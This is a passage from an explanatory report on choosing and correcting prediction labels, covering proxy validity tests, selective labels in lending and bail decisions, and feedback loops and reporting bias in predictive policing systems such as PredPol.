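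Those two effects can run in opposite directions. The care coordinator may improve patients' health while adding to their recorded spending, so a cost label would make them look sicker. The team can use the diagram to see whether it needs to worry only about how the organisation records outcomes or also about how its past decisions changed those outcomes. The diagram doesn't show how large the error is.

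The test that exposed the health-cost algorithm requires a second label. The analyst sorts people into bands by score and compares the average of the second label between groups within each band. Mhasawade and colleagues work out when this comparison is informative. If the second label is a result of true need and is otherwise unrelated to group membership, a gap between groups at the same score implies a gap in true need. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because a noisy second label can hide a real difference. If the second label is itself biased, as diagnoses may be, the analyst has to consider the direction of the bias.

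### Assuming a range of error rates

When no second label exists, the team can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how large the recording error would have to be to change its conclusion. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend this analysis for influences that researchers can't observe, and suggest simulating the worst plausible case.

For a yes-or-no label, let *q* be the share of a group with a positive label, *s* the share of true cases that the records capture, and *f* the share of the remaining people whom the records wrongly mark as cases. The true rate *π* is then

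*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the two-group example, *f* was zero. Now suppose that the hospital does not know its recording rates, but its doctors believe that the records capture between 80% and 95% of need in group A and between 50% and 80% in group B:

| | Label rate | Assumed recording rate | Possible true need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 27% | 80–95% | 28–34% |
| Group B | 18% | 50–80% | 22.5–36% |

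The hospital cannot tell from these ranges which group has the greater need, but it could if it knew the ratio of the groups' recording rates. Group B has the greater need if its rate is less than two-thirds of group A's, because 18/27 is two-thirds. Even a small rate of false positives would change the estimates. If the records captured 60% of true need in group B but also wrongly marked 2% of its healthy people as needing care, the estimate for that group would fall from 30% to about 28%.

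The result is only as accurate as the assumed ranges. The formula corrects a group's average, so applying it to individual scores also assumes that recording is equally complete at every level of risk within the group. That will often be false, because doctors are more likely to notice severe illness than mild illness.

### Coston's falsification test

Coston (2026) provides a formal test of discriminant validity. The analyst names one or more acceptable labels, called permissible proxies, and something the model should not be predicting, called an impermissible proxy. The impermissible proxy might be race or, for a tool meant to detect depression, a related condition such as chronic pain. Some correlation between the model's scores and the impermissible proxy is acceptable, but the model passes only if its scores predict the permissible proxies better.

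The test has three steps:

1. On one part of the data, calibrate the scores separately to each outcome, by fitting a curve that turns a score into a probability of that outcome.
2. On another part, calculate each person's loss for each outcome. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from what happened.
3. Test whether the loss for the impermissible proxy is reliably higher than the losses for the permissible ones. With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and checks whether the impermissible one tends to come out worst.

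Coston tried this on American law-school data, with a model that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict above-median first-year grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law-school grades and passing the bar exam. About half of the students had above-median first-year grades, but the data recorded 93% of students as white. Scores centred on 50% are therefore poor estimates of the probability that a student is white, even if they rank students by race very well. Calibrating the scores to each outcome first corrects this and shows how much information about race they contain. Without calibration, the model would have appeared to pass the test for race.

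With the step included, the model passed for gender but not for race. Of the four outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%, while race was the best predicted for 91%. A second version of the model, trained to prevent an adversary from recovering race, also did not pass for race.

Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive. The test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that ought to fail, but it sets no limit on the chance of failing a valid one. A failure may mean that the model predicts the wrong thing or that the sample was too small to show that it predicts the right one. The team should first collect more data. If the model still fails, the team should reconsider the choice of label rather than keep adjusting the model until it passes.

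Caution is also needed because an outcome as lopsided as race in these data can look well predicted by a model with no information about it. Such a model could give every student a 93% chance of being white, and its average logarithmic loss would be about 0.25. A model with no information about grades could do no better than give every student a 50% chance of above-median grades, for a loss of about 0.69. Neither more data nor calibration would remove this difference.

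Other evidence supports the finding that the original model failed. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common the outcome is, was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the three measures of success. The failure of the adversarially trained version is harder to interpret, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the success measures (0.14 to 0.21). An analyst could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring how much the scores improve on a constant prediction for each outcome.

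COMPAS did not pass the test for being under 25 or for race, although it narrowly missed the threshold for race (*p* = 0.0255 against 0.025). As Coston acknowledges, even a clear pass would not have solved the larger problem, because a score can predict arrest better than it predicts race while arrest remains a poor measure of offending.

### How data scientists choose labels in practice

All of these procedures start with a construct and work towards the data, but real projects often start with the data. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen what to predict. "Bricolage" means making do with the materials at hand. Most of those interviewed started with a label they already had, looked for problems with it and changed it until it seemed good enough.

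The data scientists weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily the label's definition would transfer to another place. They were often more willing to compromise on validity than on accuracy. One would proceed only if the AUC reached 0.7. Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, began with heart disease but switched to a measure of kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The new label was closely related to biomarkers the model already used as features, so it was unclear whether the model was predicting anything new. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a tool for use in a clinic.

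An organisation that fixes the required accuracy and lets validity vary will favour labels that are easy to predict. This is dangerous because a label may be easy to predict for the same reason that it is wrong. For instance, past spending predicts future spending well partly because people who struggle to get care one year will probably struggle the next.

But some of the improvised checks were thorough. One data scientist worked with a vet to define diseases in animal records, comparing the definition with written notes on individual animals and revising it 20 to 30 times. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. The interviews are too few to show how common either kind of practice is, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks.

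Published research has the same weakness. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels et al., 2025) examined ten papers on clinical tools that used the text of health records, and found that three had labels that did not match the clinical goal. In each case the developers knew about the mismatch but carried on with the data they had. One tool was supposed to recommend the best treatment for back pain, but it learned to predict which treatment patients had been referred to, and the data did not record whether that treatment worked. The abstract still described the model as suggesting "optimal treatments". An assessor should look out for product descriptions that name the construct when the model predicts something else.

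### Whether an imperfect label can be good enough

Developers can fairly object that every label is imperfect. An organisation that waited for a flawless measure of need would never act, and its existing rules and staff rely on imperfect measures too. One participant in the interview study defended a makeshift measure of reading ability, arguing that the stakes were low, but would have applied a stricter standard to university admissions.

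This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a team should still find out how large the error is and whom it affects. An organisation can often do this by measuring the true outcome for a small sample. Suppose the hospital sends nurses to assess 670 randomly chosen people in each group. If 30% of people have a need, the nurses will find about 200 of them in each group. By checking how many of those people's needs were recorded, the hospital could establish that the recording rate is within about 4 percentage points of 90% in group A and within about 7 points of 60% in group B. If recording is equally complete at all levels of risk, the hospital would then know that a score of 18% in group B means a true probability between 27% and 34%.

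Meta checks its product measures in a similar way. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that compares a proxy with the outcome it replaces wherever the company has both. The procedure first checks whether those cases represent the whole population, then examines individual errors, overall estimates and whether the relationship holds in other settings. The company can correct a proxy that is consistently too high or badly calibrated, but not one that ranks cases poorly. In six uses the paper describes, Meta accepted a proxy in four, sometimes after correcting it, and rejected every candidate in the other two. One of those rejections stopped the company from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

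Meta can do this because its true outcomes are mostly just slow or expensive to obtain, so it can wait or pay for some of them. A court cannot obtain a sample of defendants' actual offences, and a benefits office can seldom be certain what a claimant intended. Such organisations have to assume a plausible range of error for the label. If the decision about whom to detain or investigate would change within that range, the label is not good enough for that decision, whatever the model's AUC.

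## Accounting for outcomes that past decisions kept from view

Even a valid label may be missing for many of the people a model will score. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. A bank learns whether an applicant would default only if it lends the money. These are called selective labels, meaning outcomes that an organisation records only for people who received a certain decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. Police patrols raise a related problem, because officers record more crime in the places they visit.

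The analyst should first make sure missing outcomes are left blank in the data. If a court's database stores "no missed hearing" for every detained defendant, a model trained on those records will rate the people whom judges considered riskiest as the safest to release.

### What a test on past approvals leaves out

Suppose a bank holds out a fifth of its old loans and finds that its new model predicts their outcomes well. Everyone in that test had passed the bank's earlier screening, but the model will score everyone who applies. Refused applicants may have features that hardly any borrower has, such as a very low income. They may also be riskier than borrowers with identical records, if a loan officer refused them over a warning sign that nobody entered in the database. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" if the recorded features account for the decisions, and "missing not at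 random" if the decisions also depended on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome.

The resulting error can be large. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that learned only from the loans it had approved. When its model was tested on those loans, about 1.4% of the applicants it would accept appeared to be bad risks. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was 21%.

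They also had real data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the usual way. The model's AUC on the random sample was about 0.80, and estimates of it based on the usual approvals were typically wrong by 0.12.

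### How wide the range is without assumptions

Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants and 5% of those default. These defaulters make up 3% of all applicants. The other 40% of applicants might all have repaid, or they might all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants lies somewhere between 3% and 43%. If *a* is the share approved and *d* is the default rate among them, the overall rate *D* must satisfy

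*ad* ≤ *D* ≤ *ad* + (1 − *a*)

The width of this range is the share of applicants refused, so more applications handled in the same way would not narrow it. The range is almost useless for a selective lender. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that LendingClub, an American lending platform, rejected 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans with known outcomes, of which 8,644 defaulted. The default rate among all these applicants could therefore have been anything from 2% to 89%.

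To narrow the range, the bank has to assume something about the people it refused. If they would have defaulted at *k* times the rate of those it approved, then *D* = 3% + 2% × *k*, and if *k* is between 1 and 3, the overall default rate is between 5% and 9%. The lower limit on *k* assumes only that the bank's past decisions were no worse than chance. The upper limit needs evidence, perhaps from years when the bank was less strict.

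Working backwards from the decision is often easier. If the bank is considering lending to some of the people it now refuses, and would break even at a default rate of 12%, the plan makes sense only if *k* is below 2.4 for those people. Loan officers can debate whether *k* is below that threshold much more usefully than whether the data are "biased".

The bounds can also reveal a problem in the data. Monedo's file contains 39,579 approved applications and 18,047 refused ones, an approval rate of 69%. Even if every refused applicant had fallen behind, the overall share of applicants falling behind would have been only 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. The file and the sample therefore cannot represent the same mix of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applications. At those rates, the two figures are compatible if between 73% and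 84% of refused applicants would have fallen behind.

Researchers have since extended this kind of reasoning to more complicated measures. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for some measures of performance when an algorithm might improve on a judge who sees more than the recorded data. Getting a single figure requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision.

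### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, which gives them a source of evidence that banks lack. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, the more lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom the stricter judge would have detained. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these outcomes to compare a model with human judges through a method called contraction.

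Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 135 of them miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 800, and 104 of them miss a hearing.

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released and rank them by the model's predicted risk.
2. Remove the riskiest 100, as if the model had detained them. Suppose 40 of these people missed a hearing.
3. Compare the remaining 800 releases, with 95 missed hearings, with the strict judge's 800 releases and 104 missed hearings.

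The model results in nine fewer missed hearings at the same release rate. With only 1,000 cases each, a difference of nine could easily be luck, so a real comparison would need many more cases. No outcome has to be guessed, because the model only detains people whom the lenient judge had released.

The method therefore cannot evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also tests a mixture of the judge's and the model's decisions, because the 100 people the lenient judge detained stay in jail even if the model would have released them.

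Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, go further by estimating what share of defendants would miss a hearing if a judge released everyone. In the example, 13% of those released miss a hearing when the release rate is 80%, and 15% do when it is 90%. A straight line through these points gives 17% at a release rate of 100%. Arnold and colleagues applied this idea to New York's bail judges and report that correcting for the missing outcomes made predictions more accurate and removed the discrimination they measured.

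The extrapolation can fail badly if judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example about rulings on negligence, with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 590 people liable, 20 of them wrongly. Another finds 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly, and so looks more lenient overall while being much harsher on careful people. Suppose these were bail decisions and the negligent people were defendants who would miss a hearing if released, so that the true rate among all defendants was 60%. The first judge would release 41% of defendants, and 7% of those released would miss a hearing. The second would release 49%, and 55% of those released would miss one. A line through these two points would put the rate of missed hearings above 100% before the release rate reached 60%.

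### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and others, 2018) is the best-known use of these comparisons. It uses records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so Kleinberg and others trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

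The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in this study chiefly means failure to appear.

One objection is that judges see things the data don't record, such as whether a defendant arrives with a supportive family or threatens someone in the courtroom. If judges use such information well, the people they detained were riskier than released people with the same records, and releasing them based on the model's predictions would be a mistake.

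Kleinberg and others tested this in two ways. First, they used contraction, which needs no assumption about the people whom lenient judges detained, and found that the model still chose additional defendants to detain better than the stricter judges did. Second, they trained another model to imitate the judges by predicting each release decision from the recorded data alone. The real judges should have outperformed this imitation if their private impressions were useful, but they did worse, which suggests that what they saw in the courtroom distracted them more than it helped.

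These tests are good evidence that the judges' ranking of defendants could be improved. The headline figures are less certain, because a large cut in detention would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes had to be estimated from those of released people with similar records. The imitation test compares averages, so judges may still have valuable information about a minority of defendants.

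Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the same data using a method developed by Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both private information and differing preferences. The method looks for patterns of release that no judge with accurate predictions would produce, whatever the judge preferred within stated limits. Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This claim is more cautious than the earlier one, and since 20% is a lower limit, other judges may make such mistakes too.

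### Filling in the missing outcomes

A lender that uses a single automated scorecard cannot compare lenient and strict decision-makers. Instead, lenders often estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. The crudest version assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Other versions train a model on past borrowers and use its predictions as labels for some or all of the refused applicants.

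Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine corrections for missing outcomes on Monedo's data and checked them against the random sample. Only four ranked better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. Ignoring them gave an AUC of 0.80, treating them all as bad risks gave 0.67, and the best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues had designed, gave 0.82. That method labels only refused applicants who are similar enough to past borrowers to predict but different enough to add information.

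Imputation was much more helpful for testing a model than for training one. The procedure draws a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the probability from an older score, then calculates the AUC across all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. At Monedo, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method relies on the older scores being roughly right about refused applicants, which is more plausible where approvals are fully automated than where staff often overrule the score. In simulations of such overruling, the estimates were less accurate but still better than those from approved loans alone.

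Another common correction gives more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants, but it works only if such borrowers exist. LendingClub's minimum credit score in 2012 was 660, so reweighting its loans could not show how people with a score of 600 would have repaid. The same feature may also be recorded differently for the two groups. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's records give the amount requested for rejected applications, but for issued loans they give an amount that its credit department may have reduced.

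De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement between experts to fill in missing outcomes. If many experts would consistently refuse a certain kind of case, the analyst assigns it a bad outcome. This is sensible when the experts have good reasons for agreeing, but if they share a prejudice, the method adds that prejudice to the training data.

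More sophisticated statistics may not help either. In 2013, Bücker and others modelled a German bank's lending decisions to correct for 5,780 applications it had refused. The bank had approved 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. One of the researchers returned to the data in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) and concluded that the records cannot determine how large the correction should be. An analyst can detect this problem by varying the assumptions and checking whether the answer changes while the fit to the approved loans stays about the same.

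### Retraining on approved cases only

A lender that collects more data will correct only some of its model's mistakes. Defaults on loans the model wrongly approved enter the next training set, but the lender never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A bank whose model underestimates how likely self-employed applicants are to repay may therefore refuse nearly all of them for years without recording an error.

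Kozodoi and colleagues ran their simulated lender through 500 rounds of applications, retraining the model on all approved loans after each round. The model gradually improved as the number of loans grew, but it never performed as well as a model also trained on the outcomes of refused applicants. On average, the share of bad risks among its approvals was about 6 percentage points higher.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a similar bank with data on real borrowers from Taiwan, China and the United States. As the bank retrained its models, accuracy fell slightly, while precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of good applicants who are approved) rose. They warn that an observer would think the system was improving while its training data became less representative. A lender should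 therefore track who is missing from each new training set. If a group still applies but has almost stopped receiving loans, that is a warning sign even when every performance measure is rising.

### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the model would refuse. Suppose the bank with the 60% approval rate gets 10,000 applications a month and approves a random 3% of the 4,000 it would otherwise refuse. If 24 of these 120 borrowers default, the default rate among people the model would refuse is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 27%. The rate among all applicants is then between 8% and 14%, whereas without the experiment it could have been from 3% to 43%.

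The bank must record which approvals were random and how likely each one was. When it retrains the model, each of these 120 borrowers should count about 33 times, because each stands for about 33 people the bank could have chosen. If loan officers can veto the random approvals they dislike, the sample is no longer random and the original problem returns.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this remedy in further experiments on three existing datasets. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to reveal how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. A lender that considered only accuracy would have approved none of them, even though approving some improved the quality of its rejections. But the experiments required data on everyone's outcome, so the "rejected" applicants were people to whom a real lender had already given credit. Learning from people whom real lenders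 turn away may be much more expensive.

Random approval benefits borrowers who can repay, but Monedo's experience suggests that it can harm those who cannot. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell seriously behind on their payments, roughly 530 more than would have at the usual rate. The company lost money, and the borrowers may have been left with debts, collection calls and worse credit records.

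*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests limiting how often a lender approves applicants below its usual threshold and how far below it goes. The lender could also start with a very small loan or a low-limit card. These limits reduce the harm, but they also reduce what the lender learns. It learns nothing about people below the lower threshold, and someone who repays €100 might still default on €5,000. A lender could also waive late fees on these experimental loans and keep defaults on them off credit records, so that borrowers are not penalised for its experiment.

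The stakes are higher in criminal justice. Jailing people at random would be indefensible, and would not show whether they would have appeared in court. Releasing a few more defendants at random would show this, and Liu and colleagues point out that defendants are presumed innocent and that detention should be reserved for those at greatest risk. But a released defendant might hurt someone who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Where cases are already assigned at random to judges who differ in leniency, a court should use that variation before creating any more.

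## Correcting for data that the model's own decisions collect

Some crime records exist only because a police officer was there to make them. If a model learns from those records and also determines where officers go, its forecasts influence its own training data.

This is a central objection to predictive policing, in which police use past crime records to forecast where crime will happen and send patrols there. (Other systems score people instead of places.) The best-studied system is PredPol, which almost sixty American cities used in 2015, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson explains that many early programmes have since ended or changed, but that forecasts are now common in everyday police software.

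### How PredPol makes a forecast

PredPol divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet. Its method, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, comes from the study of earthquakes. One tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary may do the same if the burglar returns to a familiar street. The predicted crime rate in a square at time *t* is

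λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times *tᵢ*. θ is the average number of further incidents each one triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today adds 0.02 to the expected number of crimes per day, and half that after a week. Each shift, officers receive a map of the 20 or so squares with the highest rates in their district and visit them between calls.

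The formula contains only recorded incidents. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that it therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime happens. They distinguish reported incidents, such as a burglary a resident phones in, from discovered incidents, such as drug possession an officer notices on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where patrols go.

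### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied discovered incidents by comparing drug arrests in Oakland with an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

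Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This disparity arose without feedback because the old records were already lopsided. To simulate feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra incidents to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas widened over the year.

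PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they had chosen drug crime because they could check it against a survey. The loop would appear even if the survey estimates were wrong, since it depends only on officers finding more crime where they are sent. This is a good answer about the mechanism, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how strong the loop would be in a real city or whether it would arise for burglary.

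### Why the loop runs away

Ensign and colleagues explain the mechanism with an urn. In their example, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

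Let *x* be the share of red balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. The chance that a day adds a red ball is *x*λ_A, and the chance that it adds a black one is (1 − *x*)λ_B. The expected share of red among new balls is therefore

*x*λ_A / (*x*λ_A + (1 − *x*)λ_B)

If the two areas have equal crime rates, λ cancels and this share is *x*. New balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, so the urn has no tendency towards an even split. Chance in the early draws moves the share up or down, and later patrols preserve the result. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, including 95 to 5. With many balls at the start, the long-run share stays close to the original share. An urn that began with 609 red and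 379 black balls would almost always settle between 59% and 65% red, so old records would set the allocation permanently even though the areas had the same amount of crime.

Suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If patrols start evenly split, the share of red among new balls is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.055), or 47.6%. This is below 50%, so the red share falls. It keeps falling because, whenever the current red share is between 0% and 100%, the red share among new balls is lower. In the long run all patrols go to B, although its crime rate would justify only 52% of them.

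If the department kept every record, A's records would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. But PredPol gives more weight to recent incidents, and forgetting old ones speeds up the drift towards B. Ensign and colleagues modelled this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" used an urn model to simulate patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents in Lum and Isaac's data, which had 609 and 379. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, so the first area's share was 56.7%. When the urn contained only discovered incidents, 1,000-day simulations converged on sending all patrols to that area.

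### Adding the crimes that residents report

Real systems also use incidents that residents report, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Suppose that reported and discovered incidents each get half the weight, and that both follow the true crime rates. The expected daily additions are then:

- Area A: ½λ_A + ½*x*λ_A = ½λ_A(1 + *x*)
- Area B: ½λ_B + ½(1 − *x*)λ_B = ½λ_B(2 − *x*)

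The urn settles when new balls arrive in the proportions it already has, so

*x* / (1 − *x*) = λ_A(1 + *x*) / (λ_B(2 − *x*))

With the Oakland rates, this becomes 0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 59.9%. The reports have removed most of the error. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much depends on the mix of records:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols sent to the first area |
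|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Before worrying about runaway loops, an assessor should therefore find out what proportion of the training records came from patrols. The error also grows with the difference between the areas' rates. When Ensign and colleagues paired the first area with a quieter one whose rate was 2.36, the first area's true share was 61.0%, but equal weights would give it 65.9%.

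### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents, but no reported ones, before the data reach the model. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the incidents its officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the urn, the chance of adding a red ball becomes *x*λ_A(1 − *x*) and the chance of adding a black one becomes (1 − *x*)λ_B*x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current allocation.

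Suppose a visit to either area has a 10% chance of finding a crime. Over 1,000 days, 900 visits to A produce 90 incidents and 100 visits to B produce 10. The department keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. It could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. This is the same arithmetic that made each randomly approved borrower count about 33 times. Dividing the counts uses all the data, but a single incident in a rarely visited area can then change the forecast a lot.

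The correction can be made without access to the software's internals. Ensign and colleagues filtered the incidents going into PredPol and left its formula unchanged. PredPol's allocations had varied wildly between simulated years, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct share, though they remained noisy.

Several of the correction's assumptions are less realistic. The simulated officer chooses an area at random with known probabilities, whereas a real department sends officers to the top squares on a list. A square that is never on the list has no chance of a visit, so no weight can recover the crimes officers would have discovered there. For the correction to work, the department would have to send some patrols to other squares at random. The correction also assumes that an hour of patrol reveals the same fraction of crime everywhere, that patrols do not prevent crime, and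 that residents of every area report the same fraction of it.

A simpler choice is to train only on reported incidents, which removes this loop. The model then learns nothing about offences that nobody reports, and it depends even more on the assumption that residents report evenly.

### When some districts report less than others

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested that assumption with figures from Bogotá. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes, and had it choose the 50 squares of the city with the most predicted crime each day. The simulation had no patrols, so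 there was no feedback loop.

The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model gave it only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, got 126.1% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it.

If two areas have equal crime but residents report 30% of it in one and 15% in the other, a model trained on reports will send two-thirds of patrols to the first. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not fix this, because it adjusts only incidents that police discover, not those that residents report. Reports are a flawed label for crime, just as arrests are a flawed label for offending.

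Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. Most districts then got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 13% multiplies every square's forecast by nearly eight, including squares where a few chance reports had made the forecast too high. Correcting individual squares would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of tiny areas. An assessor can't guess which neighbourhoods report least, either. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and attacker were Black.

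### Patrols that prevent crime

The urn model also leaves out deterrence, which is the reason for sending patrols. Jabri measured that effect in an unnamed American city of over a million people. In November 2019 the city added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used to produce its PredPol maps, which changed the squares that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old maps in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar squares that the old method selected but officers were not told to patrol.

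| Recorded incidents per 1,000 squares per shift | Average in PredPol squares | Estimated effect of sending the map |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

The estimated fall in serious crime is about 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 60%. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. The evidence for a rise in traffic incidents is only suggestive, because the confidence interval includes zero. The city had no data on where its police cars went, so these are the effects of telling officers to go to a square, whether or not they went.

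These results imply feedback loops that run in opposite directions. Burglary falls where officers go, so the forecast falls too and the patrols move on, perhaps too early. To correct for this, the department would need a record of which squares it had patrolled, just as the hospital needed a record of which patients the nurses had called. Recorded traffic offences rise where officers go, because officers have to be there to notice them. This city did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts, so that loop did not form, but a department that did use them could expect patrols to raise the forecast and the higher forecast to bring more patrols. Calls about gunshots, which were among the inputs, also rose. Some may have come from officers, or from residents who were more willing to call with police nearby, in which case even reported incidents depend on patrols.

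In the patrolled squares, arrests for serious violent crime also fell for white people without falling in proportion for Black people. The evidence for this difference was weak within the squares (*p* = 0.085) but stronger when Jabri included the surrounding squares (*p* = 0.019). Black people also accounted for a disproportionate share of the additional traffic arrests. A system can therefore reduce crime while widening racial disparities in arrests.

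### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and officers weren't told which had been used. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

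The racial make-up of arrests did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions (*p* = 0.70) or within the chosen squares (*p* = 0.40). Arrests within the squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326. Reported crimes there also roughly doubled, because the algorithm picked squares with more crime. Arrests did not increase across whole divisions.

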